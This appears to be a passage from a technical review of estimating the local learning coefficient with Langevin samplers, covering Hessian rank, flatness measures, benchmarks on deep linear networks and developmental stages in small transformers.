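The speed of the fluctuations does not fit an ordinary quadratic valley with a few steep directions, although the results so far look like one. In a quadratic valley, the relaxation time in these runs would be the same at every temperature, but it grew in proportion to 1/T and varied over four orders of magnitude. Jules and colleagues also measured the Hessian at 1,000 points along the settled chains and found that its eigenvalues grew in proportion to T.

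They attribute both results to the shape of the cross-entropy loss. Near the decision boundary, the loss on a correctly classified example is roughly B × exp(aw), where increasing w moves the boundary towards the example. The low-loss region is nearly level up to this exponential wall. A hotter chain climbs higher up the wall, where the curvature is greater. The second derivative of the exponential is a² times the loss, so average loss and average curvature rise together.

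Jules and colleagues therefore warn against inferring a quadratic loss from quadratic-looking fluctuations. The count of 20 to 60 is an equivalent number of quadratic directions, and the real number of constrained directions could be larger. In their one-weight model with a = B = 1 and a cutoff 20 units from the boundary, a single walled direction adds about 0.08 to the LLC estimate at nβ = 1000, while a quadratic direction would add ½ (own calculation).

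A control run started from random weights instead of a minimum. The loss kept changing, and its average over a late stretch of the run grew only as T^0.22. Multiplying this average by nβ gives a value that grows as (nβ)^0.78, with no plateau (own calculation). The study covers one small architecture and random data. By the same reasoning, networks trained with squared error should have an effectively quadratic loss.

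### Reading the Hessian rank from the average loss

The rank of the Hessian is the number of directions with nonzero curvature. Bar, Mulayoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Expected Loss of Preconditioned Langevin Dynamics Reveals the Hessian Rank*, proved that a sampler can measure it on a quadratic loss. They consider the motion

dw = −G × loss gradient × dt + G × Σ^(1/2) × dB,

where the matrix G rescales the gradient and Σ is the covariance of the noise. Starting from a minimum with zero loss and Hessian H, the expected loss at time t is

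¼ × trace of ΣG(I − exp(−2GHt)).

If the noise satisfies ΣG = σ²I, each direction with positive curvature eventually adds σ²/4, however steep it is, and each level direction adds nothing. Hence

rank = (4/σ²) × long-run average excess loss.

With nβ = 2/σ² and no pull, this is exactly twice the LLC estimate (own calculation). The theorem is therefore the effective-dimension formula in the limit of a vanishing pull and small steps. Like the LLC estimate, it is weak in short runs, because the average must extend well beyond the relaxation time of the flattest direction with any curvature.

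When G and Σ are both the identity, the expected loss at the start of the same run rises at a rate of half the trace of the Hessian. In the three-direction example, the sharp direction accounts for 99% of this early rise but only half of the final level (own calculation). A single loss curve can therefore give both the total curvature, from its initial slope, and the number of curved directions, from its final level.

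Bar and colleagues tested the method on five-layer linear networks, for which the rank is known to equal the number of inputs times the number of outputs. The networks had 320 to 327,680 weights. They ran 100 trials per size, each starting at a randomly chosen minimum, and the typical error was between 0.3% and 6.9%. An existing method based on the spectrum had errors of 12% to 19% with the same number of iterations.

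They also applied it to a 753-weight network that removes noise from images of handwritten digits. The run was unstable without preconditioning, so they used a fixed preconditioner G taken from the Adam optimizer. The estimated rank was 133, and the 133 largest eigenvalues made up more than 98.5% of the trace. The older method estimated a rank of 34, and the 34 largest eigenvalues made up 88%. This check can reveal an estimate that is too low but not one that is too high, because including more eigenvalues always covers more of the trace.

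The method returns 2λ whenever the sampler has converged, but this equals the Hessian's rank only where the second derivatives determine the local shape of the loss. For w⁴ it would return ½, although the Hessian at the minimum has rank 0. For u²v² it would approach 1, the rank along the axes away from the origin, although the rank at the origin is also 0 (own calculation).

### Older measures of flatness

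Most papers on flatness measure it by the largest eigenvalue or the trace of the Hessian. Two other measures average over a neighbourhood instead of taking derivatives at a point.

Expected sharpness is the average rise in loss after adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight. It comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the test error of a randomly perturbed network. Huang and Deng explain that the bound is tighter when large perturbations raise the loss only a little. For small σ, expected sharpness is approximately ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian.

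Local entropy measures how much low-loss volume surrounds a point. One version is the logarithm of the average of exp(−nβ × excess loss) over the Gaussian that defines the pull. Its negative is the local free energy, which is higher for a more confined minimum. The derivative of the free energy with respect to nβ is the mean excess loss, so the free energy is also the area under a temperature sweep that plots nβ × mean excess loss against the logarithm of nβ.

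The table compares the measures on four losses, using σ = 0.1 for expected sharpness and nβ = 1000 and γ = 1 for the free energy (own calculation).

| Measure | Three-direction example | Same, with curvature 1,000 instead of 10 | w⁴ | u²v² at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Trace | 10.1 | 1,000.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected sharpness | 0.05 | 5.0 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
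| Local free energy | 6.9 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| λ | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The largest eigenvalue measures curvature only in the sharpest direction. The trace includes every direction, but the sharp direction contributes a hundred times as much as the flat one. At the two fully degenerate minima, the largest eigenvalue, the trace and the rank are all zero, so none of them can distinguish w⁴ from w⁶ or either from a constant loss.

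Expected sharpness still works at a degenerate minimum if one averages the actual loss instead of using the Hessian trace. Doubling the noise width σ multiplies it by 4 on a quadratic loss and by 16 on w⁴, so varying σ reveals the order of the loss. But the value at a single σ doesn't separate order from steepness, and when the Gaussian noise has equal width in every direction, the sharpest directions dominate the average. Lau and colleagues point out that their LLC estimator has the same form as expected sharpness, except that it includes a factor nβ and draws perturbations from the local posterior instead of a Gaussian. The local posterior is narrower where the loss is steeper.

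Local entropy also remains finite. It combines sharpness and degeneracy, since the free energy in the table rises by 2.3 when the sharp direction becomes a hundred times sharper, while λ does not change. Earlier researchers often approximated local entropy with the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. Lau and colleagues object that this is ill-defined for neural networks, because a single zero eigenvalue makes the logarithm infinite. They accept that the approximation can be repaired for a benign kind of degeneracy, but not in general.

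### The rescaling objection

Dividing the weights entering a ReLU unit by α and multiplying those leaving it by α changes the curvature of the loss but not the network's output. Laurent Dinh and colleagues used this rescaling in 2017 to argue that naive sharpness cannot explain generalization, since two networks with identical predictions can differ arbitrarily in sharpness.

The table extends the earlier example of the loss (uv − 1)² at two points that represent the same function. With nβ = 1000 throughout, it uses γ = 1 unless stated otherwise (own calculation).

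| Measure | u = 1, v = 1 | u = 10, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue and trace | 4 | 200 |
| Rank | 1 | 1 |
| Expected sharpness, σ = 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Local free energy | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Step-size limit | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| λ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| LLC estimate, perfect sampler | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LLC estimate, perfect sampler, γ = 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| LLC estimate, ε = 0.00001 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

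The step-size limit, the eigenvalue, the trace and expected sharpness all fail the test. Contrary to Huang and Deng's claim, local entropy does not resolve the ambiguity in this example, because the Gaussian that defines the neighbourhood uses distance in the original weights.

The true λ provably stays the same under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Lau and colleagues argue that such a change multiplies the volume of low-loss weights by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which affects the constant in the volume law but not the exponent. The volume itself can still change enormously. For a unit with 100 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, α = 2 would shrink it by a factor of 2⁹⁰ (own calculation).

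The finite-temperature estimate is only partly invariant to rescaling. Without the pull, it would be exactly invariant, because rescaling multiplies all volumes by the same factor, which cancels from an average. A weak pull has little effect on this invariance, but a pull of γ = 1,000 lowers the estimate at one point by a fifth and leaves the other nearly unchanged. The step size can cause a larger error. At ε = 0.00001, the step size is far below the limit for the first point but half the limit for the second, which doubles the second estimate.

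Lau and colleagues rescaled two adjacent layers of small ReLU networks, varying α over eight orders of magnitude, and the LLC estimates stayed the same within statistical error. Plain SGLD would have needed prohibitively small steps, so they used a preconditioner with entries calculated by hand from the known α to compensate for the rescaling. The result supports the claim that the estimate is invariant when the sampler is well scaled. For a trained network, nobody knows the right scaling in advance, and the experiment did not test whether an adaptive sampler would find it.

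### Evidence on flatness and generalization

Many studies have found that flatter minima tend to generalize better to new data. Bruno, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, describe the correlation as consistent, but say that the right definition of sharpness and its precise relation to generalization remain open. Rescaling alone shows that low curvature is not necessary for good generalization, though low curvature could still be a useful target during training.

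Bruno and colleagues tested this with a sampler called fSGLD, which evaluates each gradient at randomly perturbed weights. On average it follows the gradient of

loss + (σ²/2) × trace of the Hessian,

apart from higher-order terms, so it penalizes expected sharpness at almost no extra cost. They compared it with ordinary SGD and with two versions of sharpness-aware minimization, SAM and ASAM, which reduce the highest loss within a small neighbourhood and need two gradients per step. The table shows test accuracy for ResNet-34, an image classifier, averaged over five runs. The first two datasets contain human labelling errors, and WebVision consists of noisily labelled images from the web.

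| Method | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N | WebVision | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 89.3% | 58.5% | 71.9% | 22.0 |
| SAM | 91.5% | 59.2% | 73.5% | 41.3 |
| ASAM | 91.7% | 60.8% | 73.5% | 41.4 |
| fSGLD | 91.4% | 61.5% | 74.0% | 23.7 |

All three flatness-seeking methods beat SGD on every dataset. On CIFAR-10N, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace were also smaller with fSGLD than with SGD or plain SGLD. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers intervened on flatness. But perturbing the weights may also help in other ways, such as making wrong labels harder to memorize, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of curvature.

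The trace also can't separate sharpness from degeneracy. On u²v² it is 2(u² + v²), so a trace penalty pushes the weights along the axes towards the origin, which is the most degenerate point (own calculation). A method designed to find flat minima may therefore find degenerate ones. Bruno and colleagues did not measure the LLC.

Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum each lowered the LLC estimate and raised test accuracy, even where training loss had fallen to zero. But sharpness may have contributed to these estimates. With ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and chains of up to 3,000 steps, directions with curvature below about 0.04 would have added less than a tenth of their full contribution, assuming the value of nβ that the paper recommends (own calculation). A network with the same λ but lower curvature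 could therefore have had a lower estimate. Repeating the measurement with longer chains would help show how much of the trend is due to degeneracy.

In a second experiment, they compared SGD with entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to favour high local entropy, on a digit classifier with 1.9 million weights. Over 80 training runs, entropy-SGD found minima with lower LLC estimates, though the estimates for both were around 1,000. This result links local entropy to the LLC, but not to accuracy on new data.

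A low λ does not always mean a simple function either. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one weight that outputs w⁸ × f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) × f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. Learning the identity requires w = 1, where λ = ½, and learning the table requires w = 0, where λ = 1/16. They consider the example contrived, but it means any link between degeneracy and generalization must depend on how real architectures represent functions.

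## Testing the readings on models with known geometry

An LLC estimate can pass the usual checks and still be wrong if the chains have not reached the flattest directions. Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a trained network, so the estimates have to be checked on models whose geometry mathematicians have already worked out. Cai's runs on w² and u²v² were tests of this kind, with one and two weights. Deep linear networks allow the same test with 100 million weights.

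### Why deep linear networks have exact answers

A deep linear network has N weight matrices but can only compute functions that a single matrix could. Its loss landscape is much more complicated, because many combinations of matrices have the same product. The smallest example has two layers of width one and a target of zero, which gives the loss u²v².

In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest λ among all the global minima of such a network, for any number of layers and any widths. If every layer has width d and the target matrix has rank r (its outputs fill r dimensions), the formula simplifies to

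λ = ½r(2d − r) + (N + 1)D²/(4N) + a(N − a)/(4N),

where D = d − r and a is the remainder of D ÷ N (own calculation from Aoyagi's theorem). With a single layer this is d²/2, the value for a regular minimum. More layers lower the middle term from D²/2 towards D²/4, even though each one adds d² weights. Furman and Lau found that λ also falls with depth in random networks of varying width, with up to 800 hidden layers.

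Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi showed how to find λ at the other minima. Their method classifies a minimum by the rank of each weight matrix and of each product of neighbouring matrices. The table gives some of the possibilities for two layers of width 10 and a target of rank 4 (own calculation).

| Rank of first matrix | Rank of second matrix | Directions with curvature | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
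| 4 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 5 | 9 | 95 | 47.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 91 | 45.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 64 | 45.5 |

A regular minimum with the same 200 weights would have λ = 100. In the first three rows, λ is half the number of curved directions, so the Hessian's rank is enough to compute it. In the last row, the 64 curved directions contribute only 32 to λ, and the other 13.5 comes from directions in which the second derivatives are zero. Several valleys of minima meet at this point, as the two arms of the cross do in u²v², and the valley with the most dimensions determines λ.

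Deep linear networks do not contain every kind of degeneracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that λ in these networks is always half the local codimension, the number of directions that lead out of the largest valley through the point. In general, half the codimension is only an upper limit on λ. For w⁴, half the codimension is ½, twice the true value of λ.

### How the benchmark works

Furman and Lau were the first to test SGLD on deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights. They drew the weights at random, used the resulting function as the target, and compared SGLD's estimates of λ with the values from Aoyagi's formula. The two agreed well at every size, and also at minima that the networks had reached by training. But the formula gives the lowest λ among all minima, and a randomly drawn minimum may have a higher one.

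Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity by constructing minima whose λ they could calculate. They used two kinds:

- Special minima are the most degenerate. Every matrix starts with r ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, with r at most half the width, and Aoyagi's formula gives λ.
- Generic minima are usually less degenerate. Each matrix starts with a random number of ones in random positions, and finding λ requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which is feasible only for small networks.

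In both cases they then applied a random change of basis between layers, which makes the weights look less artificial without changing λ. Each change of basis stretches any direction by a factor between 0.61 and 1.65. This narrow range keeps the computation numerically stable, but it probably also makes the nonzero curvatures much more alike than in a trained network, where they can span many orders of magnitude.

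| Approximate number of weights | Minima | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | generic and special | 2–5 | 5–50 |
| 100,000 | special | 2–10 | 50–500 |
| 1 million | special | 2–20 | 100–1,000 |
| 10 million | special | 2–20 | 500–2,000 |
| 100 million | special | 2–40 | 500–3,000 |

Each experiment covered 100 learning problems, with one chain of 50,000 steps per problem. The estimate used only the last 5,000 steps. The other settings were a million training examples, batches of 500, γ = 1 and nβ = n/log n, or about 72,000.

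The benchmark compares plain SGLD and RMSProp-SGLD with three other samplers. AdamSGLD rescales the steps as RMSProp-SGLD does and replaces the current gradient with a running average. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) gives the weights momentum and friction. The stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT) does the same but adjusts the friction as it runs, to keep the momentum at the right level.

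Hitchcock and Hoogland scored the samplers by relative error, (λ − estimate)/λ, which is positive when the estimate is too low. They also recorded how many runs failed numerically and how often the estimates ranked two networks correctly.

### Accuracy across step sizes

Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size. RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. With plain SGLD, a significant fraction of runs diverged at the step sizes where the average error was close to zero. The advantage of the two adaptive samplers was clear at 1 million and 10 million weights, smaller at 100 million and less certain at 100,000.

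Part of RMSProp-SGLD's advantage may come from using one step size for a whole class of networks. At these minima, the sharpest curvature grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, so the step-size limit of plain SGLD falls by a factor of about ten between 2 and 20 layers. A step size that suits the shallow networks makes the deep ones diverge. If the gradient noise matches the curvature, as discussed earlier, RMSProp-SGLD reduces that factor to about three (own calculation). Tuning plain SGLD separately for each network might therefore reduce the difference between the two samplers.

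Furman and Lau had the same difficulty when they tuned the settings once per size class. The average acceptance probability in the Metropolis test varied widely between networks of similar size. Based on their experience with models whose answers are known, they recommend adjusting the step size until this average is between 0.9 and 0.95. Calculating it at one step in twenty is enough.

The adaptive samplers also ordered the networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes, at least in the larger classes. Some step sizes that were too small to give accurate estimates still gave a good ordering. This makes sense if small steps lower all the estimates by a similar proportion. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider order more important than accuracy for many applications, such as following one network through training.

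However, ordering these networks is an easy test. At the special minima, λ lies between about 0.26 and 0.47 times the squared width. In the largest class the squared width varies by a factor of 36, so ranking the networks by width alone would put most pairs in the right order (own calculation). By contrast, checkpoints of one network all have the same width, and their λ may differ by only a few per cent.

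### More and less degenerate minima

The two kinds of minima can be compared in the smallest networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland chose the most accurate step size for each sampler and each kind of minimum.

| Sampler | Generic minima | Special minima |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | accurate | too low |
| RMSProp-SGLD, AdamSGLD | too high | slightly too high at most |
| SGHMC, SGNHT | accurate | similar accuracy |

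All five samplers gave more variable estimates at the special minima. The two momentum samplers did best overall, but that ranking may not hold for large networks. At the special minima of networks with 100 million weights, RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD did better than the momentum samplers, and nobody can calculate λ for generic minima at that size.

Larger steps did not correct plain SGLD's underestimates and mostly caused more numerical failures. The underestimates probably occur because the special minima have many directions without curvature, along which the loss rises noticeably only after the chain has spread some distance. In the 200-weight example, an estimate that reflected only the curved directions would be 32 instead of 45.5, or 30% too low (own calculation).

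Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the adaptive samplers' overestimates. One possible cause is that both samplers omit the correction term for position-dependent rescaling.

### A harder test with two weights

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) provides known values of λ for a kind of degeneracy that deep linear networks lack. Its algorithm calculates λ exactly for any polynomial loss with two weights. After a limited number of changes of variable, it obtains λ from the Newton polygon, a shape built from the polynomial's exponents.

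They applied it to small networks that use the same 2 × 2 matrix in every layer and square each value between layers. The entries of the matrix depend on two weights, and λ describes the point where both weights are zero. They then ran SGLD from that point with the DevInterp library, using γ = 1, ε = 0.00001 and five chains of 10,000 steps.

| Layers | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
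| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

The chains were too short for the deeper networks. With five layers, the loss grows as the 62nd power of the sum of the two weights, up to constant factors. After 10,000 steps that sum is typically about 0.45, and 0.45⁶² is less than 10⁻²¹. The typical chain has therefore not yet reached weights where the loss is noticeable, and the pull needs about 200,000 steps to settle the chain (own calculation).

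Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that they used the same settings for every network, so the errors are not the lowest that SGLD can achieve. The errors show what can happen when someone reuses one architecture's settings on another. The estimates preserved the order of the networks much better than the values. They put 42 of 45 pairs of networks in the right order, counting the variants that raise values to the third or fourth power instead of squaring them (own calculation).

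The exact algorithm took between 0.05 seconds and about 20 minutes per network, including the time to expand the polynomial. SGLD took 7 to 10 minutes on different hardware. The exact algorithm cannot handle whole networks of normal size, but one could freeze all but two weights of a larger polynomial network, calculate λ for those two, and compare it with the estimate from a sampler restricted to the same two weights.

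### Abrupt failure as a warning

When a model's true λ is unknown, the way a sampler fails matters as much as its accuracy. When Hitchcock and Hoogland raised the step size of RMSProp-SGLD too far, its estimates quickly became orders of magnitude larger than half the number of weights, which is the highest value λ can have. The loss traces also developed large spikes. Anyone sweeping the step size would see the problem and choose a smaller step.

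AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, and its loss traces do not clearly show that the step size is too large. Plain SGLD can return a believable number from a bad run. Some step sizes that give accurate estimates with plain SGLD also make many runs diverge, so an experimenter who discards the failed runs and averages the rest cannot tell whether the result is right.

Checking an estimate of λ against its upper limit, half the number of weights, detects only large errors. In a deep linear network with 20 layers, an estimate at a special minimum could be more than 20 times too high without exceeding that limit (own calculation).

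### An attention head in a language model

Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared plain SGLD and RMSProp-SGLD on a real language model, a transformer with four attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. They trained it for 75,000 steps on the Pile, a large text collection. At checkpoints throughout training, they let the sampler change only the roughly 33,000 weights (own calculation) of a single attention head, and tried four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003.

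For the head shown, RMSProp-SGLD gave similar curves of LLC estimates over training at different step sizes, while plain SGLD did not. RMSProp-SGLD also had fewer spikes in its loss traces, and it returned an error value instead of a number when the step size was too large.

This agrees with the benchmark but is weaker evidence, because without a known λ, consistent curves could still be wrong. The two samplers also used the same values of ε, but RMSProp-SGLD rescales its steps, so the same ε gives different actual step sizes and the range may have suited one sampler better.

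Ji and colleagues used a different kind of reference on Pythia-1B, calculating the curvature of their divergence-based loss directly. They then evaluated a quadratic approximation of the loss, based on that curvature, on the same draws as the loss. The approximation has an exact answer, half the effective dimension, for any temperature and pull. Any difference between the two averages must come from terms beyond the curvature. This comparison can't establish the true λ, but it can show whether a sampler has moved so far from w* that the curvature at w* no longer describes the loss it measures.

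### Modular addition

An earlier test used nonlinear networks. In 2023, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* compared SGLD estimates with theory for networks that add two numbers modulo a prime p. Each network embeds the two numbers, transforms them separately, adds the results, applies a GELU and produces a score for each possible answer. Researchers already knew that such networks solve the task by learning several independent circuits, each of which represents the numbers as points on a circle.

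For networks that generalized to unseen sums, the estimate grew linearly with p, as theory predicts. The expected value for a network with one circuit was about 4p, but the measured value was about 8p, averaged over five runs for each prime. Networks with more than three times as many weights gave only slightly higher estimates.

The project then replaced addition with a random table of answers, which a network can only memorize. The estimate now grew roughly as p². Up to p = 25, apart from a constant offset, it was close to 0.8p², the number of entries the network had to memorize. At p = 25, these fits give about 500 for memorizing and 200 for generalizing (own calculation).

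The growth with p is better evidence than the values, because a constant error factor would not turn linear growth into quadratic growth. The project suggested that the extra factor of two arises because the sampler explores solutions that use at least two circuits, but did not test this. Networks trained with p = 53 had between four and seven circuits, and their estimates agreed to within about 10%, whereas a count of curved directions should grow with the number of circuits.

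The test is limited as a benchmark because the theoretical values describe an idealized network, not the exact minimum that each training run reached. Training was also less complete for primes above 50, and the quadratic fit for memorizing networks worsened above p = 25. The agreement held for what the project called an appropriate choice of settings, but a researcher without a prediction to match may choose different ones.

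### Comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Where λ is unknown, one can still test a fast sampler against a slow one that is known to be correct. *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (Zambon, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference. It gives the weights random momentum, simulates their motion with full-batch gradients, and accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that corrects for the simulation's numerical error. With enough moves, it samples the exact distribution.

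Their own sampler uses minibatches and momentum. It regularly measures the minibatch noise in each weight's gradient and reduces the injected noise to match, so the total stays at the intended level. It also gives each weight an adjustable mass, which keeps the minibatch noise small compared with the total. Plain SGLD does neither, so it needs small steps or large batches.

The test networks had three layers and classified noisy random patterns into ten groups. Zambon and colleagues ran the two samplers on the smallest network, which had 11,160 weights, and compared the average loss, the size of the weights and the training error at a range of temperatures. The results differed by about 2%. The difference in average loss was slightly larger at low temperatures, where chains can get stuck in local minima and the results depend on the run.

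On small networks, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo explored the weights faster than the minibatch sampler. With about a million weights, a single Hamiltonian Monte Carlo move took 3,200 seconds, and the chain hardly left its starting point. A step of the minibatch sampler took about 0.05 seconds, and its chain reached the full equilibrium spread.

The comparison supports minibatch sampling with controlled noise, but not plain SGLD. It did not include LLC estimates, in which a 2% error in the average loss could become much larger. The distribution also differed from the local posterior because a penalty pulled the weights towards zero instead of w*. The earlier comparison by Furman and Lau is closer to normal LLC estimation, but covers only one small architecture.

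### Success without a guarantee

No existing theorem explains why local sampling works on deep linear networks. The usual convergence proofs and Watanabe's theorem about the estimator do not apply to these runs, and the divergence theorems suggest that a chain run forever would fail.

Hitchcock and Hoogland think it may be possible to prove convergence for a sampler confined to a bounded region. But such a proof would not cover their own runs, which had no boundary. They think the central question is what determines the region a chain effectively explores.

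In flat directions, the length of the run often determines how far the chain spreads. In Furman and Lau's largest networks, with ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 50,000 steps, a weight that does not affect the loss moves by about 0.03. The pull toward the starting point would let it spread to 1, but only after about 100 million steps (own calculation). A theorem about the chain's final distribution would therefore describe a far larger region than the one the chain explored to produce the estimates.

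A useful theorem would have to cover a chain of limited length that starts at a minimum. It would need to show that the chain is unlikely to reach weights where its steps become unstable, and that the volume of low-loss weights already follows the power law with exponent λ over the short distances the chain explores. The second condition depends on the network as well as the sampler, so it may hold for deep linear networks and fail for a transformer.

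## Reading the geometry of networks as they train

Researchers can compare an LLC estimate with the exact λ for a deep linear network. They have no exact value for a transformer partway through training, so they compare the curve of estimates with a separate measurement, such as the network's behaviour. Several studies have found close agreement. Readers can judge that agreement only if they know whether the sampler worked equally well at every checkpoint and whether the loss or sharpness alone would have produced the same curve.

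### Why the LLC should change in steps

The prediction comes from Bayesian statistics. The free energy of a region of weights is lower the more posterior probability the region holds. Watanabe showed that for large n it is approximately

n × loss + λ log n.

With few examples, a simple solution (low λ) can have lower free energy than a more accurate one. As the number of examples n grows, the loss term dominates. For example, a solution with a loss 0.01 lower and a λ 100 higher has the lower free energy above about 117,000 examples (own calculation). The posterior should therefore jump from simpler solutions to more accurate ones, and λ should rise at each jump.

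*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* calculated λ at several critical points of a toy network and confirmed that the main predicted jump occurs in the posterior. It also proposed that Bayesian jumps of this kind underlie abrupt changes during ordinary training. This remains a hypothesis, because nobody has worked out how SGD training relates to the posterior.

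### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the source of the tuning guide discussed earlier, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used LLC curves to divide training into stages. They trained a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million weights, and a regression transformer with about 50,000 weights. They smoothed each curve and placed a stage boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of the training step was close to zero. They then looked for changes in the network during each stage.

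| Model | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | learns which token tends to follow which |
| Language | 900–6,500 | starts to use word positions and learns common short sequences |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | heads that attend to the previous token start to form; LLC estimate falls |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form, which continue a sequence by finding an earlier copy of it |
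| Regression | 0–1,000 | learns the best prediction that ignores the examples in the input |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | learns to infer the rule from those examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalization weights go to zero; LLC estimate falls |

A fifth stage in each model lasted until the end of training. In the regression model, the researchers found no significant change during it.

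Some of this evidence comes from interventions. Removing the language model's position information barely changed its loss in the first stage, but raised it from the second stage on. Other matches are weaker evidence, because the researchers were looking for changes that fitted the stages, and many things change during training. The falling estimates also don't fit the simple picture of jumps to higher λ. A lower λ at constant loss would reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem.

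The stages recurred in five training runs of each model, apart from some differences late in training. But a later study trained three more copies of the language model, and some of its runs had no stage in which the whole-model estimate fell.

The researchers used the same sampler settings, injected noise and batches at every checkpoint of a model. They tuned the settings on final checkpoints and then checked them on a subset of earlier ones. On the language model they used ε = 0.001, nβ = 21.7, γ = 100 and 20 chains of 200 steps. At γ = 100, the pull toward w* is strong enough to settle even the flattest directions within a few dozen steps. It also limits the effect of a nonzero gradient at w*. A gradient of length 1 would lower the estimate by at most about 5, compared with about 470 at γ = 1 (own calculation). This may be why the estimates stayed stable at checkpoints that were not minima.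 But directions with curvature below about 5 contribute less than half their full amount, so the curve leaves out much of the flatter geometry.

### Attention heads with different histories

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) returned to the same language model and estimated a separate LLC for each of its 16 attention heads by letting the sampler move only that head's weights. Independently, they classified the heads by behaviour. Some attended to the previous or current token, some were induction heads, and the rest, which they called multigram heads, mostly memorized common sequences of tokens.

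The curves started out similar and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm grouped them by type without being given the classification. The researchers chose the number of clusters by eye, and each layer has only eight heads, so the match could be partly luck. However, four clustering algorithms largely agreed, and clusters fitted to the first training run also sorted most heads correctly in three others.

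A more demanding test used the loss on computer code instead of general text. At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical LLC estimates on general text, but one had a clearly higher estimate on code, which suggested that it specialized in patterns common in code. The researchers then disabled each head and looked at the tokens whose predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher estimate, the affected tokens were more often part of punctuation and other structural patterns, as expected.

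The final ranking of the heads is weaker evidence about degeneracy, because ranking them by the trace of the Hessian, or by the effect of replacing a head's output with its output on other text, gave almost the same order. The LLC curves over training add more, since they had clear peaks where the trace was noisy.

All checkpoints had the same settings, with ε = 0.001, nβ = 30, γ = 200 and four chains of 200 steps. Skipping burn-in lowers the estimates by only about 3% (own calculation), because the strong pull settles the chains quickly. The inverse temperature may have mattered more. When Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC of the whole model on other datasets, the fall between 6,500 and 8,500 steps came slightly earlier on some and flattened out on others. They think the increase in nβ from about 22 to 30 is a more likely cause than the datasets. They trust the order of their estimates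 more than the values.

### One step size for a whole run

The errors described earlier, from overshooting in sharp directions and from short chains in flat ones, change as the network trains, so using the same step size at every checkpoint does not guarantee a fair comparison.

The table shows the three-direction example at five hypothetical checkpoints. The first two curvatures change, the third stays at zero, and λ is 1 throughout. The chains use nβ = 1000, γ = 1 and full gradients, and the estimates leave out the first third of each chain (own calculation).

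| Checkpoint | Sharp curvature | Flat curvature | ε = 0.0001, 1,500 steps | ε = 0.00005, 3,000 steps | Perfect sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 0.995 |
| B | 20 | 0.1 | 1.50 | 1.16 | 0.995 |
| C | 20 | 0.01 | 1.30 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| D | 5 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| E | 5 | 0.001 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

At the larger step size, the estimate rises by 40% and then falls by more than half. The number of degenerate directions never changed, but someone who saw only this curve might conclude that the network became more complex and then simpler. Halving the step size ε shrinks the peak, which reveals the overshooting. The later decline remains because twice as many steps of half the size don't explore any further along the flat direction. Correcting the decline would take a longer chain and a weaker pull.

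Sharpness varies this much in practice. For the language model, Wang and colleagues found that the largest Hessian eigenvalue reached about 5,000 during training but was much smaller most of the time. On a quadratic loss, a sampler with their settings would double the contribution of a direction with curvature 60 and diverge if the curvature exceeded about 127 (own calculation). A single head may be far less sharp than the whole network, so their chains were not necessarily unstable. But a head's sharpness could rise enough to inflate its estimate without making the chain diverge.

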